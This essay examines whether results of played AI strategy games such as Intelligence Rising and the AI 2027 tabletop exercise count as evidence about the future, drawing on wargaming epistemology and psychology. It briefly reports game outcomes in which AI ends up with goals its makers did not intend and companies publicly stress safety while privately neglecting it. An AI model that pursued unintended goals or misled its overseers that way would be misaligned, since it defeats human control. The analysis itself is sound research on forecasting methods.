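# Whether outcomes of played AI strategy games count as evidence of plausibility

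## What an AI strategy game is, and what it would mean for its result to be evidence

An AI strategy game, which organisers also call a tabletop exercise, is a facilitated exercise in which people play actors such as governments and AI companies through a future in which AI advances. It descends from the wargame, which according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) took its modern form in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres. In a wargame, unlike a written scenario or a panel discussion, the players' decisions change the course of events, and the players then have to respond to the results.

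The most fully described AI strategy game is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed from a role-play first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, and identifies recurring patterns across 43 sessions. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of games about the period after human-level AI arrives. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) compiles observations from 26 of those games on economic disruption, including what participants thought a society would need to get through it.

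People soon cite such results in arguments about the real world. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news article about Intelligence Rising, treated the project as validating a growing alarm that runaway competition will drive the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Whether a game can validate such a claim depends on how its outcomes come about and on what exactly the claim is.

### One turn of play

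A play is one complete run of a game. In Intelligence Rising, a play takes about four hours. Each turn stands for two years, and a typical play covers ten to fourteen years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

The facilitator, who runs the game and rules on what the players' moves achieve, starts by describing the state of the world and splitting the players into four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version with eight players, who took the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of China and the United States, and the chief executives and heads of AI research of Tencent and Alphabet. Each player received a sheet on their character and organisation, because many people have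 some idea of what an American president wants, but far fewer know what the head of an AI laboratory does.

The teams plan privately, then bargain with one another over money, data, researchers, hardware or joint work on safety. After bargaining, each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. It has only two policy actions per turn, so it must choose what to attend to. An action can be almost anything the players can describe, such as a tax on a rival's products, an arms-control proposal or an act of espionage. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, requires at least one of the two actions to be public, but the team can reveal the other to the facilitator alone.

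Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which earlier advances each new one requires. For example, a team that has developed a general language model can then develop a text-completion product, which adds a point to its budget, or automated propaganda, which adds a point to its "soft power". The game keeps a running score of budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power.

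Then the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. In the version the briefing was written for, this means rolling six-sided dice and counting each five or six as a success. If one success is enough, a team with one die has a one-in-three chance, and a team with three dice has about a 70% chance. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent the team put into it.

The facilitator turns the results into a story, telling each team its private consequences and the whole room the public news. The next turn starts from that account. Avin and colleagues reproduce the account that ended an early game in Cambridge, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The year is 2035. Unemployment stands at 17.1%, a universal basic income keeps most people content, and sources have told the *New York Times* that artificial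 general intelligence exists, with estimates of its safety running from 25% to 75%. The players had chosen the policies, but the facilitator had determined the technological progress and the policies' effects, so the 17.1% is part of the facilitator's story rather than a statistic.

A play ends when time runs out or when someone meets an end condition. Under the briefing's rules, a team wins by developing a transformative technology safely, or by holding one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team develops a transformative technology with too little safety work. Afterwards, at least in the early version, the facilitator revealed the secret moves and asked the players where they disagreed with a ruling. The play produces a storyline, a sequence of events such as a race followed by an attack on the leader.

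### Who decides whether a move works

Wargamers call the step between a move and its result adjudication, and they sort games by how much of it they leave to a person. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes these main methods:

- In rigid adjudication, rules and data fixed in advance settle the result. Most commercial board wargames work this way and need no referee.
- In free adjudication, the adjudicators settle it from their own professional judgement and experience.
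- In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result and the adjudicator may alter or overrule it.

Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes the trade-off between rigid and free adjudication. Rigid adjudication is fast, but its rules cover only situations their designer foresaw. Free adjudication can handle anything the players invent and gives a fuller account of why a move failed, but it takes longer and leaves the result open to the referees' opinions. Because of the influence of those opinions, Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, counted adjudicators among a game's dominant players.

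In a matrix game, the players themselves supply the reasoning. A player proposes an action and gives several specific arguments for its success, and opponents answer with arguments against. In the form that Turnitsa describes, the referee then assigns a probability and a dice roll settles the matter. Someone playing a government might propose to slow a foreign laboratory by cutting off its supply of chips, arguing that few factories make them. An opponent might reply that the laboratory has stockpiled two years' worth. The referee, having heard both, might give the move a 40% chance and roll. Other matrix games go to a ruling or a vote instead. (The term has a second use, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues follow, for games in which a numerical table scores each action by the resources behind it.)

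Intelligence Rising was free-form in its first years, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results then depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning that person's beliefs about how technology and politics work. The technology tree and research dice added later brought the research side close to rigid adjudication. Policy actions stayed open-ended, so the facilitator still has to judge what an improvised treaty or act of sabotage would do. A storyline from the current game therefore depends on the players' choices, the designers' rules, luck and the facilitator's judgement, in proportions that vary from event to event. For example, a laboratory's breakthrough may result mostly from dice rolls, while the panic that follows may come mostly from the facilitator's narration.

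### Possible, plausible, probable

Suppose that in one play the government that has fallen behind attacks the leader's data centres before the leader can finish its most powerful system. Someone who cites this play may be making any of four claims:

- The storyline is possible. Nothing rules it out.
- The storyline is plausible. It could happen by steps that informed people find credible.
- The storyline is probable. It has a high chance, or at any rate a chance on which the speaker is willing to put a number.
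- One condition makes the storyline more likely than another condition does. An attack might be more likely, say, when the trailing government has no means of inspecting the leader's work.

People easily shift from one of these four claims to another. Avin and colleagues, for example, define a role-play as an attempt to "predict a possible future if certain strategies are employed", which combines parts of three of them.

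The claim that an attack is possible is the easiest for a game to support, but even this support is weaker than it seems, because the attack happened only in the game, where the players thought of it and the facilitator allowed it. The game is most useful in answering someone who claimed that no route to such an attack exists, because it lays out a route that both sides can inspect step by step.

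Scenario planners have considered the difference between plausible and probable for decades. They write several contrasting stories of the future so that an organisation can test its plans against each. In the 1970s and 1980s, planners at the oil company Shell declined to attach probabilities to their stories. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes whose chances add up to 100%, and nobody can write that list for a distant future that may contain things no one has imagined. Judging plausibility doesn't require such a list, because several incompatible stories can all be plausible, and adding another doesn't make the others less so. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, finds a basis for this practice in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded future events by how surprised a person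 would be if they happened. On his scale, several rival events can each be entirely unsurprising.

Other planners use numbers, and some of their methods require them. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, doubted that the field's old divisions were worth keeping, though they called their findings tentative. Their doubt is reasonable, because it would be odd to call a storyline plausible while putting its chance at one in a billion. Plausibility therefore seems to require some minimum probability.

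Above that minimum, a story can become more believable as it becomes less probable. Suppose a storyline has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before. Informed people would find every step credible, but the whole storyline has about a 17% chance of happening. If a ninth step, also 80% likely, gives the attacking president a convincing motive, the story becomes easier to believe but its chance drops to 13%. People arguing in character for four hours come up with many convincing motives.

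Internal consistency can also be mistaken for plausibility. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013) asked how plausibility relates to consistency, desirability and probability. The question about consistency matters for games because a technology tree prevents any team from reaching an advanced system without its prerequisites. The resulting storyline will be consistent, but it may still depend on a decision that no actual cabinet would take.

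A comparison between conditions can show what changes the probability of an outcome, which a single probability estimate can't, but it doesn't establish how probable the outcome is. A lack of inspection could triple the chance of an attack, from 1% to 3%, and an attack would still be improbable. A researcher could also learn that inspection matters without knowing whether the true figures are 1% and 3% or 20% and 60%.

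### When a result counts as evidence

CSER describes one aim of Intelligence Rising as making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. But a stronger feeling of plausibility doesn't by itself show that the risks are real, because a well-run game might produce it even if they weren't.

A result is evidence for a claim if the result would be more likely were the claim true than were it false. The likelihood ratio puts a size on this. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the result if the claim is false. To update a belief, write it as odds and multiply:

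odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a government losing a race to advanced AI would attack the leader. Suppose also that plays of a certain game end in such an attack 60% of the time if this claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, so an attack is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. If one play ends in an attack, their belief in the claim rises to about 27%. In 100 such cases, the claim is true in 20, and 12 of those give an attack in the game. It is false in 80, and 32 of those give an attack. The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 44 cases with an attack, or about 27%.

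| Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 20% | 71% |

If the ratio is 1, the result should not change the belief, however vivid the play. An attack that occurs in 90% of plays regardless of the truth about governments is no evidence about governments, even if that figure is striking. If an attack would count in favour of the claim, a peaceful ending has to count against it. In the example, a peaceful ending should have lowered the belief from 20% to about 14%.

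The 60% and the 40% are invented, and nobody has measured such figures for an AI strategy game. The definition still shows what a defender of a game's result has to explain. The same people play under the same rules whether the claim is true or false, so the truth about how governments behave can affect the outcome only through what the players, designers and facilitator already know about governments, and only if the game lets that knowledge shape the moves and rulings. If former officials choose as they have seen their colleagues choose, the ratio may be well above 1. If the rules for winning push every team to race, whoever is playing, a race in the game is weak evidence about races outside it. The ratio also depends on the claim. A single play might considerably raise confidence that an attack is plausible while barely raising confidence that it is probable.

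There are three broad views of what a played outcome can show. Many professional wargamers think games are for exploring, not predicting, so a storyline can prompt thought but doesn't measure likelihood. Some designers and users of AI strategy games think recurring results tell us something about the future. A third group, researchers who use laboratory methods, thinks games become evidence when someone plays them many times, varying one condition and keeping the rest fixed. The three groups disagree on four points: how much of a result is the facilitator's own judgement, how closely the players resemble real leaders, how many plays the result is based on, and how well earlier games have matched what later happened.

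## The view that games explore and do not predict

Wargamers have a maxim that games produce insights, not proofs. They often add that games are still useful. According to War Room (2020), an online forum of the US Army War College, wargames may not predict the future, but a good one leaves people better equipped to face it. Wargamers have to keep repeating the maxim partly because their clients want something other than insights. A contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* complains that many senior leaders expect a wargame to act as "an electronic oracle" that quickly evaluates their plans.

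The maxim leaves open what an insight is and why anyone should trust one. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College at the time, thought the maxim correct but incomplete, and he tried to answer both questions in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*.

### What kind of knowledge a game gives

Rubel begins with a practical theory of knowledge, in which people build simplified mental models of the world to solve problems, and a model is valid to the extent that it helps solve them. A sketch map that a walker can use to get home is valid in this sense, even though it leaves out nearly everything on the ground.

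This starting point implies that valid knowledge is partly predictive, which many wargamers dislike. Knowledge can help a decision-maker only if some choices are better than others, and someone who understands what is likely to follow from each choice will do better than someone who guesses. "Valid knowledge is predictive to that extent," Rubel writes. But thousands of small accidents outside anyone's control also shape a war, so a good decision can still fail, and he concludes that a wargame "can never be truly predictive".

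He borrows a scale from John Hanley, an operations researcher who wrote a doctoral dissertation on wargaming in 1991, to explain why people should play at all. The scale grades problems by indeterminacy, meaning how much is unknown about the starting conditions or the effects of acting on them.

| Degree of indeterminacy | What is unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that matters | The load that a bridge will bear |
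| Statistical | The starting conditions, though analysts know their probabilities | Where in a stretch of ocean a submarine is |
| Stochastic | How events will turn out from a known start | Whether a missile fired at a ship will hit it |
| Strategic | What the opposing players will choose | A chess match |
| Structural | Which factors matter, and how they affect one another | How a government would respond to a rival that had nearly built a superintelligent system |

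A problem can move along the scale. For example, finding a submarine is a statistical problem while the submarine drifts, but it becomes a strategic one when the captain starts to evade. In *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, Hanley (2017) describes structural indeterminacy as uncertainty about where to draw the subject's boundary, what to include and how the included parts are related.

Most questions about war and the arrival of advanced AI have this structural uncertainty. Hanley called such problems weakly structured, and wargaming a weakly structured tool that suits them. A statistician needs a list of possible states before starting, and a game theorist needs a list of players, moves and payoffs. Wargame players can start without either list and add new factors as they think of them.

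That freedom limits what they can conclude. Rubel infers that knowledge from a weakly structured tool is conditional, so somebody has to judge whether it applies. Engineers can be very confident in their calculations for a bridge, while pollsters can be less confident in a sample. A game theorist's answer depends on how freely the opponent can choose, and a wargame's result depends on even more conditions, because many factors matter in war and the game includes only some of them. He calls this knowledge "indicative". At its best, a game indicates what might happen in a situation and which causes might lead to which effects.

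If the leader had refused to allow inspections in the play where a trailing government attacks its data centres, then on this account an observer may learn that refusing inspections can contribute to an attack. But the trailing government in the game also believed that the leader's system would be decisive, knew where the data centres were and feared defeat more than retaliation. The designers and players supplied these conditions, and the observer still has to ask whether any actual government would meet them.

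Some of what people learn from a game doesn't depend on its story. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency discovered that existing rules required it to make a formal request for federal help in a disaster. Officials playing an AI strategy game could similarly discover that none of them had the authority to halt a dangerous training run. They would be right about that even if the storyline that prompted the question were absurd.

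### Events that happen only because it is a game

Rubel uses the term game artifact for a defect in the simulation that corrupts its causes and effects. An umpire might look up the result of a battle in the wrong table, and the mistake would then affect every later decision. A computer display might show an enemy unit far from its true position. Organisers can't excuse this as the "fog of war" unless they designed that kind of confusion into the game.

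Players also cause artifacts. They may stop trying to win because they are bored, badly briefed or annoyed that the organisers have ruled out their best move. Even committed players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in real life. Rubel's reasons are that nobody will die, that there are often no subordinate commanders to protest, and that players don't have to plan for anything after the last move. An attack on the last turn of an AI strategy game is therefore weaker evidence than the same attack halfway through, when the attacker still has to face the consequences for several turns.

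A subtler problem is that dice can produce very unlikely outcomes. In a board game that students played at the Naval War College, a weak fleet crippled a larger one by scoring five hits in a row, and one player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" The rules gave the weak fleet a hit only when a ten-sided die came up one or two, so the streak had a probability of 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand.

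Rubel accepts dice for events that really are random, such as some radar detections. He is uneasy when a die also stands for human performance. If a missile is 99% reliable as a machine and the rules give it an 80% chance of hitting, the other 19 percentage points have to cover operators' errors and clever manoeuvres by the target. He rejects the idea that dice simulate whatever the designers left out. The research dice in Intelligence Rising come close to being used that way, since they cover much of what nobody knows about how hard a breakthrough will be. If a lagging company wins because of three lucky rolls, we learn very little about lagging companies.

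A bad assumption in a game can also be mistaken for a finding. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group of experts played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively so that the commanders below them could strike first, and the commanders won a crushing victory. The post-game judgement was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought this conclusion was invalid because the political leadership had been so unrealistic.

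Rubel gives more weight to the outcomes of games with fixed rules. If the rules represent reality well, he treats the outcome as a kind of artificial military history, and an analyst can trace it back to its causes. In a freely adjudicated game, the umpires may instead start with the situation the sponsor needs on the next turn and decide what must have happened to produce it. Such games can still help people notice relationships and find defects in plans, but they can't show "who would win". Most policy moves in AI strategy games are freely adjudicated, so Rubel's restriction applies to them.

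Rubel (2014) writes in *Wargaming for Innovation* that wargames are "revelatory and indicative, not predictive and prescriptive". He adds that games can't validate a concept but are very good at uncovering its flaws. One credible way for a plan to fail is enough to show that it has a weakness, but a plan may succeed in a game only because the opponent missed a move.

He is most doubtful about strategic games, where too much is unknown to test a policy, though he thinks they can reveal incentives. A six-week game that supported the US Navy's 2007 maritime strategy led to the insight that every nation, even North Korea or Iran, had a stake in a working system of international trade and security. By this standard, Axios was wrong to treat Intelligence Rising as confirming a warning about competition. It could instead have reported how competition gave the players reasons to neglect safety.

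### Stories that players live through

Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, explain the value of games differently. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady 2011) treats a game as a story that people live through, written partly by the designers and partly by the players through their decisions. Readers can believe in a novel for a while and then dismiss it as fiction, partly because they never have to act on it, whereas players have to act and then face the consequences in front of other people. The psychological evidence offered for this is thin. In one experiment, students were slower to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election, and Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much".

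On this view, games are useful mainly because they prepare the people who play them. A leader who has spent two days failing to contain an imaginary epidemic may ask better questions in a real one, even if it differs from the game in every detail. Perla and McGrady therefore want designers to choose events for their consequences rather than their probability.

This is a sound way to train people, but it makes game outcomes harder to use as evidence. If organisers pick catastrophes because they are instructive, games will contain many of them whether or not they are likely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees the same bias in wargames about China. According to its paper *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, research teams tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening version of the enemy, which pulls the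 game towards the worst case.

Perla and McGrady also give the best example of a game that was too persuasive. Dark Winter, held in June 2001, was a game about a smallpox attack in which the former senator Sam Nunn played the US president. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate that Perla and McGrady consider far too high and that made the epidemic almost unstoppable. Nunn later testified to Congress that he had concluded from the game that public health had become a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. He described the players as desperate, and they probably were, but much of their desperation came from the infection rate the designers had chosen beforehand. Organisers of later exercises applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases.

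### Whether "could happen" is already a prediction

Rubel says that valid knowledge is partly predictive and that a game can never be truly predictive. These statements are consistent if they are about different kinds of prediction. Rubel denies that a game can support a forecast, such as a 20% chance of an attack on a data centre by 2035. But he does need claims about what an action tends to cause, because without them nobody could use a game's lessons to choose between actions.

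But a causal claim is also a conditional prediction. If refusing inspections tends to cause attacks, then among otherwise similar rivalries, attacks should be more common where a party refuses. Finding no difference in the record would count against the claim. People who say that a game revealed what X tends to cause, and also that it predicted nothing, overlook this.

Saying that an attack "could happen" is a much weaker claim than predicting one. An attack that never comes may still have been possible, so no course of events can refute the claim. But it becomes a modest forecast when someone acts on it. If a government spends $100 million on protecting data centres, and the protection would certainly prevent an attack that would otherwise cost $50 billion, the spending is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%. Officials who justify the spending by saying that a game showed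 such an attack "could happen" are assuming the chance is at least that high, whether or not they state it.

In an essay for a working group of military analysts, published in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the wargamer Perla writes, "Games do not predict—people do." A game gives a player an experience, the player takes an insight from it, and the insight may be a prediction. He warns against saying "We proved that in the wargame". His distinction is a useful correction to such claims, but it leaves open whether the game gives the player better grounds for the prediction. Perla says what matters most is whether the insight leads to behaviour or predictions that prove correct.

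A stricter reply treats games only as sources of ideas. Brightman and Dewey, in *Trends in Modern War Gaming*, argue that the value of wargames lies in the conversation among the players, and that wargames are neither experiments nor models that predict behaviour. They quote Kenneth Watman, a former head of wargaming at the Naval War College, who sees games as a way to develop questions and provisional insights that analysts must then examine by other methods. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it cannot cite a game as evidence that lagging governments attack, even if the game suggested the idea, because the evidence has to come from the later analysis.

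In a recent version of this view, a game is evidence about its players. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024) describes wargames as immersive thought experiments and treats an insight from a game as valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect their mental models, whether or not those decisions succeed. Playing an AI strategy game would then give evidence of what the players believe. The article notes that these beliefs are hard to establish, because two players can make the same move for different reasons.

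The most convincing reply is that playing a game can lead someone to a good argument, though none of these writers puts it this way. Suppose the player representing the lagging government explains that it must attack before the leader's system is finished, because afterwards it will be unable to. People who weren't in the room can assess that argument, and it would be just as strong in a memo. The argument therefore deserves citing, and the fact that the game ended in an attack adds little.

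A played game may give some support to a claim of plausibility, which depends on what informed people find credible. If informed players spent four hours looking for reasons to reject parts of the story but accepted every step, that is some evidence for the claim. The evidence is good only if the players were free to object and acting out the story did not make the steps seem more credible.

### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

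Psychologists have found that imagining an event can raise people's estimate of its chances, even when they learn nothing new about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did.

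In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its wins and losses showed no such effect. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, which had no effect beyond that of imagining it. He concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

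A later experiment, *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), measured judgements of plausibility directly. Thirty students at Boston University listed people, places and objects that they knew, and the researchers combined the items at random. For each combination, a student had 12.5 seconds to imagine a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter that might happen within the next five years. Each student imagined 90 encounters. The next day they imagined half of them three more times, without adding details. After a ten-minute break they imagined all 90 again and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

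| Kind of event | Rating after imagining it once that day | Rating after imagining it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 (not a significant rise) |

The students had no more reason to expect the repeated encounters than the other encounters. Yet emotional events, which at first seemed less plausible than neutral ones, seemed about as plausible after four repetitions. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in how easily they could imagine the events, how detailed the events seemed and how arousing they were. Szpunar and Schacter warn that these correlations don't establish causes. Their sample was small, and the events were personal encounters rather than wars.

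The effect didn't appear for neutral events in the 2013 study or for win–loss records in the 1978 study. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* describes related studies in which people rate how likely it is that certain events, such as getting stuck in a tree, happened to them as children. They then imagine some of the events and rate them all again. Psychologists call a rise in belief after imagining an event "imagination inflation". These studies are about memory, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

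AI strategy games have several of the features that were associated with higher ratings in the 2013 experiment. The events are emotional, the players go over them repeatedly, and the details accumulate from turn to turn. Suppose a player puts the chance of an attack by a lagging government at 20% before the game and 30% afterwards. Only a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 would justify that change. If the game contained no new information, the player's estimate should have stayed at 20%.

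Players usually do get some new information from a game. They hear arguments from people who know things they don't, so some change of mind is reasonable. Organisers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of playing by asking players for their estimates before and after a game, and by giving the same arguments on paper to a comparable group who don't play. If the players' estimates rose much more than the readers' did, the excess would probably come from the experience of playing.

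### Wargamers who reject the slogan

Some experienced wargamers, including Hanley, whose scale Rubel used, think their colleagues concede too much. Hanley objects to a double standard in the US Department of Defense, where many people doubt any prediction of human behaviour from a game but accept predictions from large computer simulations of combat. He considers both games and simulations "pseudoexperiments", carried out on a model instead of on reality. He thinks the human judgements in a simulation are hidden in its code, while a game's participants can openly question a ruling.

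The simulations have also done badly. Models predicted 30,000 American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, and there were about 300. Hanley repeats a rule from the Second World War that a model's error is the typical error of its inputs times the square root of their number. By this rule, a model with 5,000 inputs that are each accurate to within 10% can be wrong by a factor of seven. CSIS writes, "Games cannot predict the future—but then again, neither can most analysts." The failings of games are therefore no reason to prefer a computer model, though the poor record of simulations doesn't make games accurate.

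Hanley also argues that a realistic game may predict some aspects of the future quite accurately, because people tend to adopt the same solutions to similar problems. These aspects are the factors that govern success and the courses of action an opponent may take, and he lists military games that he says anticipated them. He would state such findings as "quasi-laws", general statements about human affairs that can survive an exception if someone can explain it adequately. "Quasi-law" describes a claim that "X tends to cause Y", when drawn from a game, better than "proof" or "insight" does. But an ingenious defender can explain away every exception, so anyone who draws a quasi-law from a game needs to state in advance what would count against it.

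Perla reports in the working group's volume (Downes-Martin and colleagues) that McGrady has argued for years that games come closer than other techniques to predicting how people will react. This is because players have to do something, if only within the game, whereas survey respondents just say what they would do. That is an advantage when the question is how a person will respond under pressure.

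Both arguments are about how people react to a situation, so they give no reason to trust a game about whether the situation will arise. In Intelligence Rising, the technology tree and the dice largely decide which systems are built and when, so a player's skill in reacting to them is not evidence about the timetable. Hanley's premise also requires similar problems, and some turns meet that requirement better than others. Officials have long experience of export controls and research budgets, which can come up early in a play. None has yet had to respond to a rival about to finish a system that could end the competition, and the most quoted storylines tend to depend on that decision.

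## The view that AI game results tell us something about the future

The people with the most experience running AI strategy games draw conclusions from how players respond to a rival that is about to win. After four years of running Intelligence Rising, its three main facilitators had become much more worried that a state falling behind would attack a competitor about to deploy its most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this change in their study of the game, which they call the first to report results from using games to anticipate the future of AI.

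### Forty-three plays of Intelligence Rising

The study covers 43 plays between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, and some plays had more than one facilitator. All three helped to design the game and write the study. Existing groups arranged 38 plays for their own members, including seven for university courses, seven for think tanks or non-governmental organisations, four for AI companies and two for insurers. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk.

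The results are what the facilitators remembered. After each play, they could fill in a form that recounted the play from start to finish and ranked how strongly eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, had featured. They completed the form for 17 of the 43 plays. For about a quarter of the plays, a facilitator had also written a report for the client. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated, gave each facilitator the forms from their own plays as a reminder.

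Saeri then led a structured elicitation in which each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours had recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's own views. Together, they sorted the answers into groups and agreed on a label for each. The question about recurring storylines produced twelve groups. The study gives almost no counts, so the table uses the study's own words for how often each pattern appeared.

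| Pattern | What happened in the plays | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwarfare | Teams stole research and cheated in private while condemning such behaviour in public | most games (deception) |
| Several winners | More than one team built the most advanced AI on the last turn | often |
| Races between companies | Companies rushed ahead whenever all research was public | almost always |
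| Races destabilise | The side in second place attacked to stop the leader | quite a few games |
| National blocs | Each country's companies sided with its government | typically |
| Taiwan | China blockaded or attacked the island, which mattered without settling the outcome | often comes up |
| Cooperation is hard | Teams agreed to slow down or build the system jointly, and then someone cheated | few agreements, with cheating common |
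| Slow governments | Policies answered problems that had already appeared, and stability fell | usually |
| US elections | A change from a Democratic to a Republican president upset earlier agreements | usually |
| Autonomous weapons | US companies agreed to develop them in return for government resources | quite a few games |
| Gathering resources | Teams competed for researchers, data and computing hardware | a lot |
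| Supply chains | Cutting off chips slowed AI and increased mistrust but did not stop progress | tends to |

The facilitators wrote their lists separately, which kept the first person to speak from steering the others. But they had exchanged lessons throughout the four years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent, so the twelve patterns are best read as observations that three well-placed people agree on.

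Several of these patterns tended to occur together near the end of a game. One team would be close to "radically transformative AI", the top level of the game's technology tree. The study compares the effects of this technology to those of farming and the steam engine. The American and Chinese teams would try to negotiate a settlement before then, usually without success. If a treaty already existed, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Teams that reached the top level then rolled dice to find out whether their system was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to a dice roll. But the dice stand for things the designers could not model, so the roll is not evidence of how much real safety depends on luck.

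The study's starkest result is that no team in any observed play delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every play. Many of the players knew the safety concerns well, and players representing companies had often told governments in earlier turns how serious the risks were.

This is probably the study's best candidate for evidence about real companies, because the players could have chosen otherwise and had reasons to. But its scope is narrow. In some plays, the teams paused AI development before the top level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this frequently led to better endings, but call such caution perhaps less realistic. So players sometimes showed restraint, but never when a finished system was within reach. They also made that last choice when the game was nearly over,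 under rules that reward deployment.

### "Further evidence" from a teaching game

In their review of earlier work, Gruetzemacher and colleagues separate games that collect data for policy from games that teach, and they put Intelligence Rising closer to the teaching games, calling it "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". Later, when they discuss American elections, they report that players portrayed a new or re-elected Republican president in different ways, and they interpret this variety as "further evidence of the critical role that U.S. political stability can play" in reducing the risks of AI.

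These two statements are compatible, since an exercise built for teaching may also reveal something, as a flight simulator can show which mistakes pilots make. But the variety among the players is weak evidence for the claim about political stability. The players differed because they did not know how such a president would behave, so the variety is evidence of their uncertainty. It would support the claim only if uniform portrayals would have counted against it, and they probably wouldn't have. If every player had portrayed a president who tore up treaties, that would have looked like even better evidence that stability matters. The study also reports that even American players were not adept at switching between presidents of different parties, which is a simpler explanation for some of the variety.

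Gruetzemacher and colleagues also use plays to infer what real governments are likely to do. In some plays, governments that had acted strongly on AI safety in early turns later moved on to other goals. Based on the course of many plays, they suggest that the attention real governments began giving to AI risk after the release of ChatGPT may also fade. They write that it is reasonable to expect late cyber operations in response to anyone's unilateral pursuit of the most advanced AI. They also recommend assessing early whether governments should nationalise AI companies.

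The facilitators also became more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. This was partly because players had portrayed the Chinese government as at least as diligent about safety as the American one. That is a large change of mind to base on a game whose players, mostly American and European, were imagining how Chinese leaders would act. The facilitators seem partly aware of this. They warn that they designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and may have steered its narratives.

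Axios left out that warning when it covered the study in March 2025. The article reported that companies in the game talked up safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and that governments falling behind sometimes turned to military action. It did not mention that these findings came from the recollections of three people who had designed the game. Gruetzemacher told Axios that a race in the game depends heavily on who governs in Washington, and that the same thing was happening in real life. This comparison makes the game look more realistic and its account of current events more convincing, even though the facilitators had been watching American politics throughout the years in which they ruled on players' moves.

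### Exercises that begin where a forecast stops

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that publishes forecasts, says that wargames informed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that it presents as its best guess. It says the scenario also drew on extrapolated trends, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. According to its *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, and the team has now run over 30.

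The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so it can run a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in its scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, the team expects major governments to consider extreme moves. The exercise therefore covers the part of the future that the team feels least able to forecast by other means.

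The team reports that every play includes cyberattacks and most end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Sometimes the governments cede power to the leading company, the AI turns out to have goals its makers did not intend, or Taiwan is invaded. A few plays have escalated to a world war. The team has found the exercise "helpful for informing our own thinking" about how events might go, and says that many participants have too.

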